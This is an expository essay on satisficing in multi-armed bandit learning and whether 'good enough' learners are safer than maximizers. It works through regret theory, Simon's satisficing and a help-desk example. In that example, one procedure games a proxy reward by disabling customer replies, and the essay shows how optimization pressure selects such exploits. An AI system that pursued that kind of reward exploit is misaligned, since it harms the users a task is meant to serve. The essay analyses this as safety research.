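# Does "good enough" learning in bandit problems bear on AI safety?

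## Bandit problems and two reasons to accept "good enough"

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of learning by trial and error. A learner chooses one of a fixed set of options, sees the reward it yields that time, and chooses again. Researchers call each option an arm and choosing it "pulling" the arm, after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look the same but pay out at different rates. The subject dates from 1933 and was first applied to medical trials, where a doctor wants to learn which drug works while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. Today websites use bandit algorithms to choose headlines, advertisements and search results.

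Most bandit algorithms look for the best arm. Some instead accept any arm whose average reward reaches a set level, because a good arm usually takes fewer trials to find than the best one. The social scientist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. Some AI safety researchers also want agents that do not maximize, but their reason is that an agent pursuing an imperfectly stated goal as hard as it can may do serious harm. A bandit learner with a threshold looks like a small working model of the agent they want, though how far the resemblance goes depends on what the threshold changes.

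### The model, and what a learner loses by learning

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) presents the textbook version of the problem, which has K arms and T trials. Each arm has its own fixed distribution of rewards, which the learner does not know. On each trial, the learner pulls one arm and sees a reward from that arm only.

One of Slivkins's examples is a news website that picks a headline for each new visitor. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, so a headline that draws clicks from one visitor in twenty has a mean reward of 0.05. A single visit reveals very little about that mean. The site has to show the same headline many times to estimate it reliably, and each visitor who sees a weak headline could have seen a strong one instead. Trying arms to learn about them is called exploration, and pulling the arm that currently looks good is called exploitation.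 A learner that only exploits may settle on a mediocre arm after a few lucky rewards and never discover a better one.

The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost, over all trials, by not always pulling the best arm. Write μ_best for the mean reward of the best arm and μ_t for the mean of the arm that the learner pulls on trial t. Then

R_T = Σ (μ_best − μ_t), summed over t = 1, …, T.

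The formula uses the true means, so a run of lucky rewards from a bad arm does not lower the regret. The learner does not know these means, so it cannot compute its own regret, which is a tool for whoever analyses the algorithm.

A learner that gets stuck on an inferior arm loses the same amount on every trial, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Good algorithms do far better, but if they are looking for the best arm, their regret must still grow at least as fast as the logarithm of T. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) gives a short proof with two arms. The first arm always gives a reward of 0. The second gives a normally distributed reward with variance 1 and a mean of either −Δ or +Δ, unknown to the learner. Each pull of the second arm adds Δ to the regret if the mean is −Δ, and each pull of the first does so if the mean is +Δ. Only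 the second arm yields any information, and after x pulls of it the risk of mistaking one case for the other is still on the order of exp(−2Δ²x).

So the learner has to balance two possible losses. Testing the second arm x times loses xΔ if the arm is bad. Giving up on it too early loses Δ on nearly every remaining trial if the arm is good, so this loss grows with the length of the run. The best compromise requires a number of tests that grows with log T, and in at least one of the two cases the regret is at least log(TΔ²/2) / 4Δ. This lower bound grows slowly but without limit. With Δ = 0.1, it is about 10 after ten thousand trials and about 21 after a million.

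Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins had proved a more general result in 1985. As the memorial paper *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) states it, a learner must in the long run pull each inferior arm at least log T / KL times. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that arm's rewards and the best arm's, which is large when the two are easy to tell apart from samples. The theorem covers "consistent" learners, roughly those whose regret grows slowly whatever the arms are. Without some such condition it would be false, since a learner that always pulls arm 1 has no regret when arm 1 is best.

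The learner does all this checking because it does not know how good the best arm is. An arm that gives high rewards might still be second best. Bubeck and his co-authors point out that knowing the best arm's value removes part of the need to explore, because an arm that keeps giving rewards close to that value is very probably the right one. A threshold for "good enough" can similarly reduce the need to explore.

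### Simon's satisficing

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticized the "economic man" of classical theory, who knows the available options, attaches a pay-off to every outcome, ranks them all and takes the highest. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. He wanted a theory that fitted "the access to information and the computational capacities" that real organisms have. His two reasons for settling for less than the best are that the chooser does not know enough and cannot calculate enough.

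Simon's example of limited computation is chess. In the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight from each side. Simon took two such positions and searched only for moves that led to a clearly won position, instead of ranking every line of play. He then had to examine fewer than a hundred lines in each.

Simon illustrated limited information with the sale of a house. Offers arrive one after another, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that meets it. Simon anticipated the objection that $25,000 is better than $16,000 even if both are satisfactory. He replied that the seller may never have both offers at once, and that beyond some point extra money may add so little that dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory is close enough.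 Neither reply implies that a higher price is bad, and in Simon's appendix a seller who receives several acceptable offers on the same day takes the highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* defines satisficing as going through the available options until one meets or exceeds a preset threshold, which Simon called the aspiration level. It also quotes his later description of people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". Many economists later treated satisficing as a form of maximizing that takes into account the resources used in searching and thinking. Simon resisted that reading because a real chooser does not usually know how much searching and thinking will require. On both accounts, the threshold is there because looking further uses resources.

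### Satisficing regret

To carry the idea over to bandits, researchers fix a satisfaction threshold S and count an arm as good enough if its mean reward is at least S. Ordinary regret is then the wrong yardstick, because it penalizes a learner for staying with a good-enough arm that is not the best. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, measure the shortfall below the threshold instead:

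satisficing regret = Σ max(S − μ_t, 0), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Pulling an arm below the threshold adds the size of the gap to the regret. Pulling any arm at or above the threshold adds nothing, however far above it lies. On this measure there is "no benefit in overfulfilling" the level and, importantly, no penalty for it either.

In practice, a radio that hops between channels needs only a channel with adequate reception, and searching for the best one wastes transmissions. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) gives the example of recommendation and advertising systems, whose operators often deploy a candidate once they are confident enough that its performance exceeds a threshold. If at least one arm lies strictly above the threshold, suitable algorithms keep total satisficing regret below a fixed ceiling however long they run, whereas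 the regret of a learner searching for the best arm keeps growing.

A threshold is reachable if at least one arm meets it, which the bandit literature calls the realizable case. If a reachable threshold S lies above the second-best arm's mean, only the best arm qualifies, and *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) notes that satisficing then becomes equivalent to optimization. That paper evaluates its satisficing learner by ordinary regret, the distance from the best arm. So even current work on satisficing can keep the best arm as the standard of success and use the threshold to get good results quickly.

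### When the reward is only a proxy

So far the reward has been the thing that matters. In practice it is often a proxy reward, a measured quantity that only approximates what the designers want. Clicks stand in for interest, and test scores for understanding. A proxy can work well over the ordinary run of options and fail badly on a few. An option that scores high on the measured reward while failing its purpose is a reward exploit. (The word has nothing to do with exploitation in the bandit sense, which is simply pulling the arm that looks good.)

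Suppose a company's help desk passes each customer request to one of four automated procedures. The company wants problems solved, but that is hard to measure, so it records a reward of 1 if the customer sends no further message within a week and 0 otherwise. Procedure A replies with a link to the manual. B sends a standard answer chosen by topic. C asks a few questions before it answers. D closes the request and disables the reply form, so hardly anyone can write again. The threshold is S = 0.60.

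| Arm | Measured mean | Regret per pull | Satisficing regret per pull | Serves its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | Sometimes |
| B | 0.65 | 0.98 − 0.65 = 0.33 | 0 | Usually |
| C | 0.72 | 0.98 − 0.72 = 0.26 | 0 | Usually |
| D | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | No: a reward exploit |

Ordinary regret compares every choice with D, so a learner that sends a thousand requests to B accumulates 330 units of regret. Satisficing regret is zero for a thousand requests to B, C or D, because max(0.60 − 0.65, 0), max(0.60 − 0.72, 0) and max(0.60 − 0.98, 0) are all 0. It therefore does not distinguish the exploit, D, from the two honest procedures, but it does let a learner stay with B or C without penalty, which ordinary regret does not.

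A learner's chance of ending up with something like D depends partly on optimization pressure, which is how strongly its way of choosing favors high measured reward compared with an ordinary choice. Suppose there are a thousand options, and the one with the highest score is an exploit. A learner that picks one option at random chooses the exploit 0.1% of the time. If it draws ten options at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best-scoring one, it chooses the exploit about 1% of the time. With a thousand draws, the chance rises to about 63%, and a complete search finds the exploit every time. The options and the proxy are the same in each case, so the difference comes entirely from the intensity of selection.

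### Cost of learning, effect on the world

Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) write near the start of *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, a much-cited engineering paper, that maximizing is often an unreasonable goal, either because "the objective itself is poorly defined" or because the resulting problem is "intractable or costly" to solve. The second is Simon's reason for satisficing. The first sounds like the safety researcher's, and it is easy to read the whole paper as support for both.

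The paper explains "poorly defined" more narrowly, as having several competing measures of performance and no agreed way to trade one off against another. A designer can then ask for an adequate level on each measure, whereas asking for the maximum would make no sense without more information about preferences. Simon had suggested the same approach for someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate and prestige. The goal in such cases is incomplete, while the help-desk company's goal is complete but wrong: every procedure gets a single score, and the procedure that helps nobody scores highest. Reverdy and colleagues do consider risk, in a variant that applies the threshold to each single reward instead of the mean. This guards against an arm with a decent average but many poor results, but not against D, whose measured results are almost all excellent.

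The two motives are meant to limit different things. Satisficing to learn faster limits the reward lost while learning. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) contains an extreme case, with infinitely many arms and future rewards that count for less the later they come. If one arm in a million is the best and one in ten is good enough, a learner that tries arms at random can expect to find a good-enough arm within about ten tries. If only the next thousand or so trials matter much, it will almost certainly not find a best arm in time.

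The help desk example shows the same reduction in exploration on a small scale, and where it comes from. Without D, C beats B by only 0.07, and by the Lai–Robbins formula a learner that must find the better of the two will send roughly 790 of its first ten thousand requests to B to confirm that C is better. A learner with a threshold of 0.60 can skip nearly all of that. With D included, the same formula gives only about 36 pulls of A, B and C together, because D's score is so far ahead. The formula is exact only for very long runs, so these figures are rough, but the contrast is too large to be an accident of the approximation. Telling nearly equal arms apart takes many pulls, but identifying an exploit with a very high score takes few, so the difficulty of learning offers little protection against this particular exploit.

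Goal restraint means limiting what an agent aims at, so that it does not push the world towards extremes its designers never considered. The number of trials does not matter for this purpose. Some proposals for goal restraint, such as aspirations and quantilizers, look like thresholds but behave differently. With an aspiration, overshooting the target also counts as a miss, while a quantilizer picks at random from the better-scoring part of a trusted range of actions.

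One way to tell which motive is at work is to imagine that the help desk has the exact measured means of all four procedures before the first request comes in. Simon's reasons then disappear, because information is complete and comparing four numbers takes almost no computation. A learner that accepted B only to save trials now has no reason to prefer it to D, and D's higher measured reward is a reason to switch. The company's reason for wanting restraint remains and is, if anything, more pressing, because the learner now knows that D scores highest without having to discover it by trial.

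## The view that good-enough learners behave less extremely

A real help desk does not know in advance how well each of its procedures works on average, and much can go wrong while it learns. The argument that good-enough learners are safer is mostly about this learning period. A learner that stops searching once it finds an adequate option spends less time on bad options, has fewer disastrous runs, and can leave strange, untested options alone.

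Reverdy and colleagues begin by claiming that satisficing "allows for less risky decision making in the face of uncertainty". They have engineering in mind, where a designer often has a specification to meet and is indifferent among the designs that meet it. They mention robots built to adapt their control policies after damage, such as a failed actuator. The robots looked only for a policy that performed above a set level, because that search finishes sooner. Michel and colleagues describe users who prefer "a safe option that achieves a required level with high probability" to more exploration in pursuit of the best. A manager assigning a job to a machine or a worker, for instance, may be content with one that reliably finishes on time rather than gamble on finding a faster one.

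"Safe" here means dependable, and neither paper is about AI safety. But safety researchers also want dependability, and bandit theory can quantify it.

### A ceiling on the total shortfall

Michel and colleagues first prove a guarantee for a simple learner, which pulls the arm with the best average so far if that average reaches the threshold, and otherwise picks an arm at random. For an arm below the threshold, let g be the gap between the threshold and the arm's mean. Let h be the margin by which the best arm exceeds the threshold. If h is greater than zero, then over any number of trials

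expected satisficing regret ≤ Σ (g + 2/g + 2g/h²), summed over the arms below the threshold.

Each term is the gap g multiplied by a number of pulls. The learner starts by pulling every arm once, which gives the first g. After that, it can pull a bad arm for two reasons. One is that the arm's rewards have been high by chance, so its average is above the threshold although its true mean is below. The probability of this shrinks exponentially as the learner pulls the arm more. Summed over a run of any length, these probabilities give at most 2/g² expected pulls, and multiplying by g gives 2/g.

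The learner may also pull the bad arm because the best arm's average has dropped below the threshold by chance. If no other arm looks acceptable, the learner picks at random, so it is as likely to pull the bad arm as the best one. But each random pull of the best arm adds to that arm's record and makes its average less likely to stay below the threshold. This adds at most 2/h² pulls of the bad arm, which gives a term of at most 2g/h².

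At the help desk, only A falls below the threshold of 0.60, with a gap of 0.20. The best arm, D, exceeds the threshold by 0.38. The ceiling is therefore 0.20 + 10 + 2.77, or about 13 units, which corresponds to about 65 requests sent to A over the life of the system. The constants come from assuming that the average of n rewards overshoots the true mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−nε²/2), and that the same bound holds for undershooting. Rewards of 0 and 1 vary less than this assumption allows, so the help desk's actual total would be lower.

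A learner looking for the best arm has no such limit. UCB1, a standard algorithm of that kind, adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. An arm's bonus grows while it goes unpulled, so UCB1 keeps pulling every arm, including A, and its satisficing regret grows with log T.

How much this matters depends on the length of the run. Suppose the help desk's rewards were normally distributed with variance 1, roughly the highest variance for which the 13-unit ceiling holds. By the Lai–Robbins formula, even the most efficient best-arm algorithm would then pull A roughly 2 log T / 0.58² times over T requests. Those pulls would create a shortfall of about 11 units after ten thousand requests, 16 after a million and 25 after a billion. For a run of ten thousand requests, a guarantee of at most 13 is therefore no great advantage, though a satisficing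 learner's shortfall may also stay well below that ceiling.

Experiments have given similar results. Michel and colleagues tested twenty arms, four of which met the threshold. Their main algorithm, Sat-UCB, soon settled on an acceptable arm, while UCB1 kept exploring and accumulating satisficing regret. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) compares several algorithms on four arms over runs of up to 7,000 trials. Most of the algorithms with a fixed ceiling on satisficing regret had stopped accumulating it by about trial 2,500. But a fixed ceiling can still be high. The regret of one of these algorithms, Phased Exploration, leveled off only after about 6,000 trials, and its total was the highest of any algorithm tested. That total was higher even than the total for Thompson sampling, a best-arm algorithm that pulls each arm with the probability that it is the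 best, given the rewards so far.

Reverdy and colleagues had earlier claimed that a learner that requires certainty must pull each arm below the threshold a number of times that grows with log T, much as a best-arm learner must, so no ceiling was possible. They borrowed the proof from a different problem, in which the learner pulls k arms at once on every trial and has to find the k best. They set k equal to the number of arms that meet the threshold.

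In the help desk example, k would be 3, for procedures B, C and D. A learner that must send requests to the three best procedures at once must keep checking forever whether A is better than B, the weakest of the three. Michel and colleagues point out that a satisficing learner needs to find only one good arm. If it has settled on C, it loses nothing by being wrong about A. This correction matters to the safety case because, on the earlier account, even a good-enough learner would have had to keep trying bad options forever.

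Michel and colleagues show that in the worst case any algorithm must lose an amount proportional to 1/g on each arm below the threshold, because an arm that falls just short is hard to tell from one that passes. With a gap of 0.01, the term 2/g alone is 200 units. In the worst case the learner still has to explore every arm, but the amount of exploration no longer grows with the length of the run. Michel and colleagues conclude that the saving does not come from arms that need no exploration.

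### How often a run goes badly wrong

The ceiling applies to an average over all possible runs. Someone who will run the system only once may care more about the chance of a disaster than about the average. The best-arm algorithms with the lowest average regret are surprisingly bad at preventing disasters.

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms whose expected regret matches the Lai–Robbins minimum. For many kinds of reward, including normally distributed ones, they proved that the chance of a regret larger than x falls only about as fast as 1/x, until x reaches a fixed fraction of the number of trials, T. Very roughly, a run of a million trials has a one-in-a-million chance of spending a large share of them on an inferior arm. This possibility adds only about one trial's worth of loss to the average, so an algorithm can have low expected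 regret despite it. For rewards of 0 and 1, the chance of such a run falls faster, but still only as a power of T.

A mistake that lasts for most of the run usually begins with bad luck on the best arm near the start. An efficient algorithm gives up on an arm after about log T poor results and then rarely returns to it, so it can take most of the run to correct the mistake. The chance of n misleading results falls exponentially with n, but because n is only about log T, the chance falls only as a power of T. Overrating an inferior arm is a much smaller danger because the learner keeps pulling that arm, so the good luck would have to continue for most of the run.

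Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, prove that the problem extends beyond particular algorithms. They call a learner light-tailed if, even on the least favorable problem, the chance of regret proportional to T falls at least as fast as exp(−T^β) for some positive β. A learner can't be light-tailed if its expected regret grows like log T on every fixed problem. A light-tailed learner has to gather far more evidence before it drops an arm. Their light-tailed policy for two arms alternates between them for roughly the first √T trials, whatever the rewards. In a run of a million trials, that is about a thousand trials, while log T is about 14.

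This made it doubtful that a satisficing learner could have both a fixed ceiling on its expected shortfall and a light tail. Feng and colleagues show that it can if some arm exceeds the threshold. In each round of their first algorithm, SELECT, an ordinary bandit algorithm proposes an arm, and SELECT keeps playing it until a cautious estimate of its mean drops below the threshold. SELECT has a fixed ceiling on expected satisficing regret but not a light tail. Its rounds grow exponentially longer, so a run that needs many of them can accumulate a lot of regret, and a bad arm occasionally passes its test for a long time.

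A modified version, SELECT-LITE, addresses both weaknesses. Its rounds lengthen more slowly, and its test is stricter, so the chance that a bad candidate survives k more trials falls at least as fast as exp(−k^ζ), up to a constant factor, where the designer chooses ζ between 0 and 1. After enough rounds, each new round has at most a one in four chance of failing and forcing the learner to start another, so a long string of failures is very unlikely. For large x, the chance that total satisficing regret exceeds x then falls exponentially in a power of x, and this bound does not get worse as the run gets longer. A higher ζ strengthens the guarantee against bad runs but raises the upper bound on average total regret.

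The threshold makes this possible because it lets the learner check its current arm without trying the others. Suppose a best-arm learner has wrongly dropped C and settled on B. B's rewards give no evidence that a better arm exists, so the learner has to go back to C to discover the mistake. A satisficing learner that has wrongly settled on A can discover its mistake from A's rewards alone, because their average will eventually settle below 0.60.

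Feng and colleagues then ran SELECT and SELECT-LITE 10,000 times each, with 10,000 trials per run, on four arms with means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and a threshold of 0.7. SELECT-LITE had fewer runs than SELECT with very high satisficing regret. Its average regret was slightly higher than SELECT's but lower than Thompson sampling's. The results matched the theory only roughly. The regret distribution had a thinner tail with ζ = 0.1 than with ζ = 0.4, although the higher value has the stronger guarantee. The lower value makes the early rounds longer, and the learner usually found the good arm within one or two of them.

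Only the best arm meets the threshold of 0.7 in this experiment. The results therefore show that a learner can use a known threshold to avoid bad runs, but they include no case where it settles for less than the best arm.

### Shortfall and harm

The fixed ceiling and the light tail both concern measured reward, so they limit harm only if harmful arms score below the threshold.

Sometimes the measured service level records the harm directly. One application Feng and colleagues have in mind is a retailer who wants products in stock 90% to 95% of the time, where the harm is empty shelves. A light tail then means that the retailer is very unlikely to miss the target repeatedly. The same holds for a cloud service that must answer 99% of requests correctly within a time limit, as long as wrong or late answers are what its operator is worried about.

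At the help desk, the ceiling of 13 units counts only requests that go to A. Requests that go to D, the procedure that prevents customers from writing back, add nothing to it. Including D even lowers the ceiling, because a very high score is easy to recognize as acceptable. Without D, the best arm would be C, which exceeds the threshold by only 0.12. The last term of the formula would then rise from 2.77 to about 27.8, and the ceiling would be about 38 units.

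### The danger of trying everything

The case against exploration depends less on the reward, because an option the learner never tries does no harm, whatever it would have scored.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give this idea a mathematical form in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their agents act in a single continuing world where actions can have permanent effects, unlike the standard bandit problem, where pulling an arm doesn't change it. The value of an agent's policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its policy eventually approaches the best value attainable from its current position.

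Asymptotic optimality is lenient in one respect, since an agent that has fallen into a trap satisfies it by doing as well as anyone could from inside the trap. But the standard must hold in every environment, which obliges the agent to keep retrying everything. Suppose an agent has tried some course of action nine times, with poor results, and never tries it again. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which the tenth attempt leads to maximum reward forever. In that environment the agent would stay below the best attainable value permanently, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after any finite number of attempts.

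Suppose some course of action, available in a situation that keeps recurring, destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1%. The agent will follow that course over and over. Its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and its chance of surviving for ever is zero. The agent can escape this only if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, reasoning that an agent in the real world that cannot even destroy itself has lost most of its ability to act. They prove that the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, assuming the real environment offers no way to keep earning near-maximum reward for ever. A weaker standard, which requires near-optimal performance only on average over time, leads to a similar result.

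One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and did not try, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity and could never find out. An asymptotically optimal agent has to find out, but a learner with a "good enough" threshold doesn't need to if walking meets it.

The difference can be large. Suppose that out of a thousand options, a hundred are good enough and one destroys the learner, and that a single trial shows whether an option is acceptable. A learner that tries every option is certain to hit the destructive one. A learner that follows the first-acceptable rule tries options in random order and keeps the first that meets the threshold, so it hits the destructive option only if that option comes before all hundred good ones. The chance of that is 1 in 101, whatever the destructive option would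 have scored.

However, a threshold alone does not produce this caution. The simple learner with the 13-unit ceiling begins by pulling every arm once. If the help desk had a fifth procedure that erased the customer database, that learner would erase the database within its first five requests. Its satisficing regret might still be low, because customers whose accounts were erased may not write back.

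An agent can also stop exploring without a threshold. Cohen and colleagues discuss an agent that maximizes expected reward according to its own beliefs about which environment it is in. In their example, one action always yields 0.5. The other either yields nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, or never yields anything. The agent tries the second action early on, when success is reasonably likely. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action would succeed on any given later attempt is at most about 1 in 103. Another attempt is then not worth losing 0.5, so the agent stops trying the second action while still maximizing expected reward. The theorem does not apply because the agent weighs possibilities by their probability and accepts that it may do badly in unlikely worlds.

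The safer agent that Cohen and colleagues propose, called Mentee, also maximizes expected reward, except when it expects to learn enough from exploring. Then it hands control to a mentor, such as a human expert, who chooses what to try. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The mentor's judgment protects against reckless experiments, so the mentor has to be someone who would not try the destructive option.

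## The view that they only learn faster

Most bandit researchers who use a threshold do so to get as much reward as possible from a limited number of trials, not to keep a learner away from dangerous options. A learner that keeps searching for the best arm may run out of trials before finding it. On this view, a satisficing learner has the same goal as any other bandit learner and collects its reward sooner.

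### Too many arms to try

*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy, makes the case with a very simple version of its infinite-armed bandit. The arms' rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each arm gives the same reward every time, so a single pull reveals its value. Each trial counts α times as much as the one before. If α is 0.99, the weights add up to 100, and a learner that knew the best arm from the start would collect almost 100 units of reward.

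An earlier version of the work, Russo, Tse and Van Roy's *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017), explains that this discount is equivalent to a run of uncertain length. With α = 0.99, the run has a 1% chance of ending after each trial. This applies to a recommendation system when the number of times a user will return is unknown.

Thompson sampling does badly here. On each trial, it draws a possible reward for every arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For an arm it has already tried, the draw is the known reward. With infinitely many untried arms, one of them always has a higher draw, so the algorithm pulls a new arm every time, even after finding one that pays 0.98. Its average reward stays at 0.5, and its discounted regret is 1/(2(1 − α)), or 50.

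Satisficing Thompson sampling settles on the first arm whose reward is within ε of the best. Russo and Van Roy set ε to √(1 − α), which is 0.1 in this case, so the learner accepts the first arm that pays at least 0.9. One arm in ten qualifies. The discounted regret is then at most

1/(2ε) + ε/(2(1 − α)) = 5 + 5 = 10.

The first term is the regret from the search, in which each failed try loses an extra half unit on average. The second is the average shortfall of 0.05 on every trial, because the accepted arm yields about 0.95 instead of 1. The exact regret is about 9.1, so the satisficing learner collects about 91 of the 100 units, while ordinary Thompson sampling collects 50.

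The tolerance ε is a compromise between searching too long and settling for too little. At ε = 0.01, the search takes about a hundred tries and the regret rises to about 25. At ε = 0.5, the search ends almost at once, but the accepted arm gives an average reward of only 0.75, and the regret is again about 25. Longer runs favor a smaller tolerance. Russo and Van Roy's formula sets it at 0.1 for runs averaging 100 trials, 0.01 for 10,000 trials and 0.001 for a million. A designer who follows the formula chooses the threshold that yields the most reward, and in long enough runs that threshold is close to the highest reward an arm can give.

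Simulations with a finite number of arms also favored satisficing in the early trials. In one, with 400 arms and 50 trials, the satisficing learner earned an average reward of 1.21 per trial, compared with 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling (rewards could exceed 1). But with finitely many arms, ordinary Thompson sampling eventually finds the best one, while the satisficing learner may keep choosing a slightly worse one forever. Over a long enough run, the satisficing learner can therefore earn less in total.

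### The same goal, measured from a lower standard

Russo and Van Roy define satisficing regret by comparing each reward with a standard that lies ε below the best. Michel and colleagues count any reward above the threshold as a shortfall of zero, but here a reward above the standard reduces the total. Lowering the standard by ε on every trial lowers the total by ε times the sum of the weights, which gives

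regret = satisficing regret + ε/(1 − α).

(The paper writes the last term as D/(1 − α). The letter ε avoids confusion with the help desk's procedure D.)

In the many-armed example, the last term is 10, so Thompson sampling's regret of 50 becomes a satisficing regret of 40, and the satisficing learner's 9.1 becomes −0.9. The gap between them is 40.9 on both measures. Since the last term is the same for every algorithm, both measures rank algorithms in the same order. Russo and colleagues note that minimizing this satisficing regret is the same as maximizing discounted reward. They add that dynamic programming could in principle find the exact maximum, but the computation is intractable. Satisficing Thompson sampling is a practical substitute.

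In the help desk example, this version of satisficing regret favors the exploit. Lower regret is better, and with the standard at 0.60, each request sent to C counts as −0.12 and each sent to D as −0.38. Under Michel and colleagues' version, which treats B, C and D alike, the identity becomes an inequality in which ordinary regret is at most satisficing regret plus the last term. The claim that satisficing serves the ordinary aim of high reward therefore holds exactly under the first definition but more loosely under theirs.

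### Fewer bits to learn

Russo and Van Roy also measure the saving in bits. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Identifying the best of a million equally promising arms takes log₂(1,000,000) bits, or about 20.

The first acceptable arm is easier to identify because it is probably near the front of the queue. With ε = 0.1, it is the first arm with probability 10%, the second with probability 9%, and more likely than not one of the first seven. The information needed to identify it is

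[−(1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) − ε log₂ ε] / ε,

which comes to about 4.7 bits, even if the number of arms is infinite. A tolerance of 0.01 raises it to about 8.1 bits.

The paper proves that satisficing regret is at most √(Γ × I / (1 − α²)), where I is the information needed to identify the target arm and Γ is roughly the squared loss of reward per unit of information learned. If Γ stayed the same, cutting I from 20 bits to 4.7 would halve the bound. But Γ can change with the target, so learning a target that takes few bits to identify may still lose a lot of reward.

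The idea comes from the theory of lossy compression, which concerns how short a message can be while staying accurate enough for its purpose. Russo and Van Roy illustrate it with a military outpost that has detailed weather readings and transcripts of intercepted messages. Its command center needs only the surprising parts to give nearly the same orders as it would with all the information. Similarly, a bandit learner needs only enough information to choose an arm whose reward is close to the highest.

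### A research program built on efficiency

Michel and colleagues give the same motive in a short public summary of their work, where they ask why AI systems should "exhaust resources hunting for optimal solutions" if an adequate one is available. One of them, Ronald Ortner, has since proposed a larger project to the Austrian Science Fund, titled *From Satisficing to Optimization in Online Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning extends the bandit problem to settings where an action also changes the situation the learner faces next. Ortner's stated goal is to develop satisficing algorithms that provably need fewer trials than algorithms aiming for optimal behavior.

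In the proposal, Ortner also complains that theory has not been able to guarantee that reinforcement learning algorithms are reliable and robust, and attributes this partly to the theory's focus on optimization. Safety researchers also want algorithms to be reliable and robust.

But the proposal still allows learners to reach the optimum. After exploring enough, its existing reinforcement learning algorithm follows the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best according to its estimate of the world. Ortner also wants to study algorithms that approach an optimal policy by satisficing repeatedly and adjusting the threshold each time. If only the best policy meets the threshold, the learner can reach the optimum while keeping regret below a fixed limit.

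According to the proposal's "Ethical and Gender-related Aspects" section, the project raises no safety-related issues because it is theoretical computer science and any tests will use artificial problems. That statement is about how the project will be carried out, so it is weak evidence on whether satisficing could make AI safer. It is consistent with the rest of the proposal, which contains no suggestion that satisficing be used as a safety measure.

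### A floor under the search for the best arm

Other researchers have limited losses during learning while keeping the best arm as the goal. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine Zonlex, a company that earns money from clicks on its website. The manager suspects that a different page would earn more, but Zonlex needs cash. It can never afford to let its total earnings fall below 90% of what the current page would have earned by then.

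Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, treats the permitted loss as a budget. Suppose the current page, the default arm, yields 0.5 per trial. The floor is then 0.45 per trial, and each pull of the default adds 0.05 to the budget. On every trial, a version of UCB1 selects a candidate arm. Conservative UCB then uses pessimistic estimates to check whether pulling that arm could push the budget below zero. If it could, the algorithm pulls the default instead. An untested arm might yield nothing and use up 0.45, so the learner pulls the default nine times before it tries anything else.

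This caution increases regret. In the worst case, the extra regret grows with the number of alternatives, and halving the permitted loss roughly doubles the extra regret. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. But the learner still finds the best arm. In simulations where the default arm had an average reward of 0.5, one arm had 0.6 and three had 0.4, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB.

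Later work has changed the form of the floor. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the floor to each choice instead of the running total, but the learner's objective is still to maximize cumulative reward. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) sets a logarithmic cap on the expected total loss relative to a fixed baseline.

Wu and colleagues consider harm as well as revenue. They mention educational games, where a poor teaching strategy could do more harm than good, and factories, where departing from established practice may be dangerous. A floor helps with such harms if they lower the measured reward. Suppose the help desk uses B as its default, with a floor at 90% of B's score, or 0.585. Each request sent to A then uses up 0.185 of the budget, which limits how often the learner can try it. Each request sent to D, the exploit, adds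 0.395 to the budget, more than any other procedure does, so using it never risks breaching the floor and leaves room for more experiments.

### A means or an end

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about people. Almost all of them accept that it can be rational to settle for a good-enough option to save time and effort for something else. They disagree about whether it can be rational to settle for less when looking further, or taking the better option, has no downside.

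Michael Slote's lecture *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985) argues that a rational person may seek less than the best for herself, and may sometimes even reject what is better. Slote later gave the example of a house seller who accepts a satisfactory offer at once because he is modest in what he wants, even though he would lose and risk nothing by waiting a few days for a higher one.

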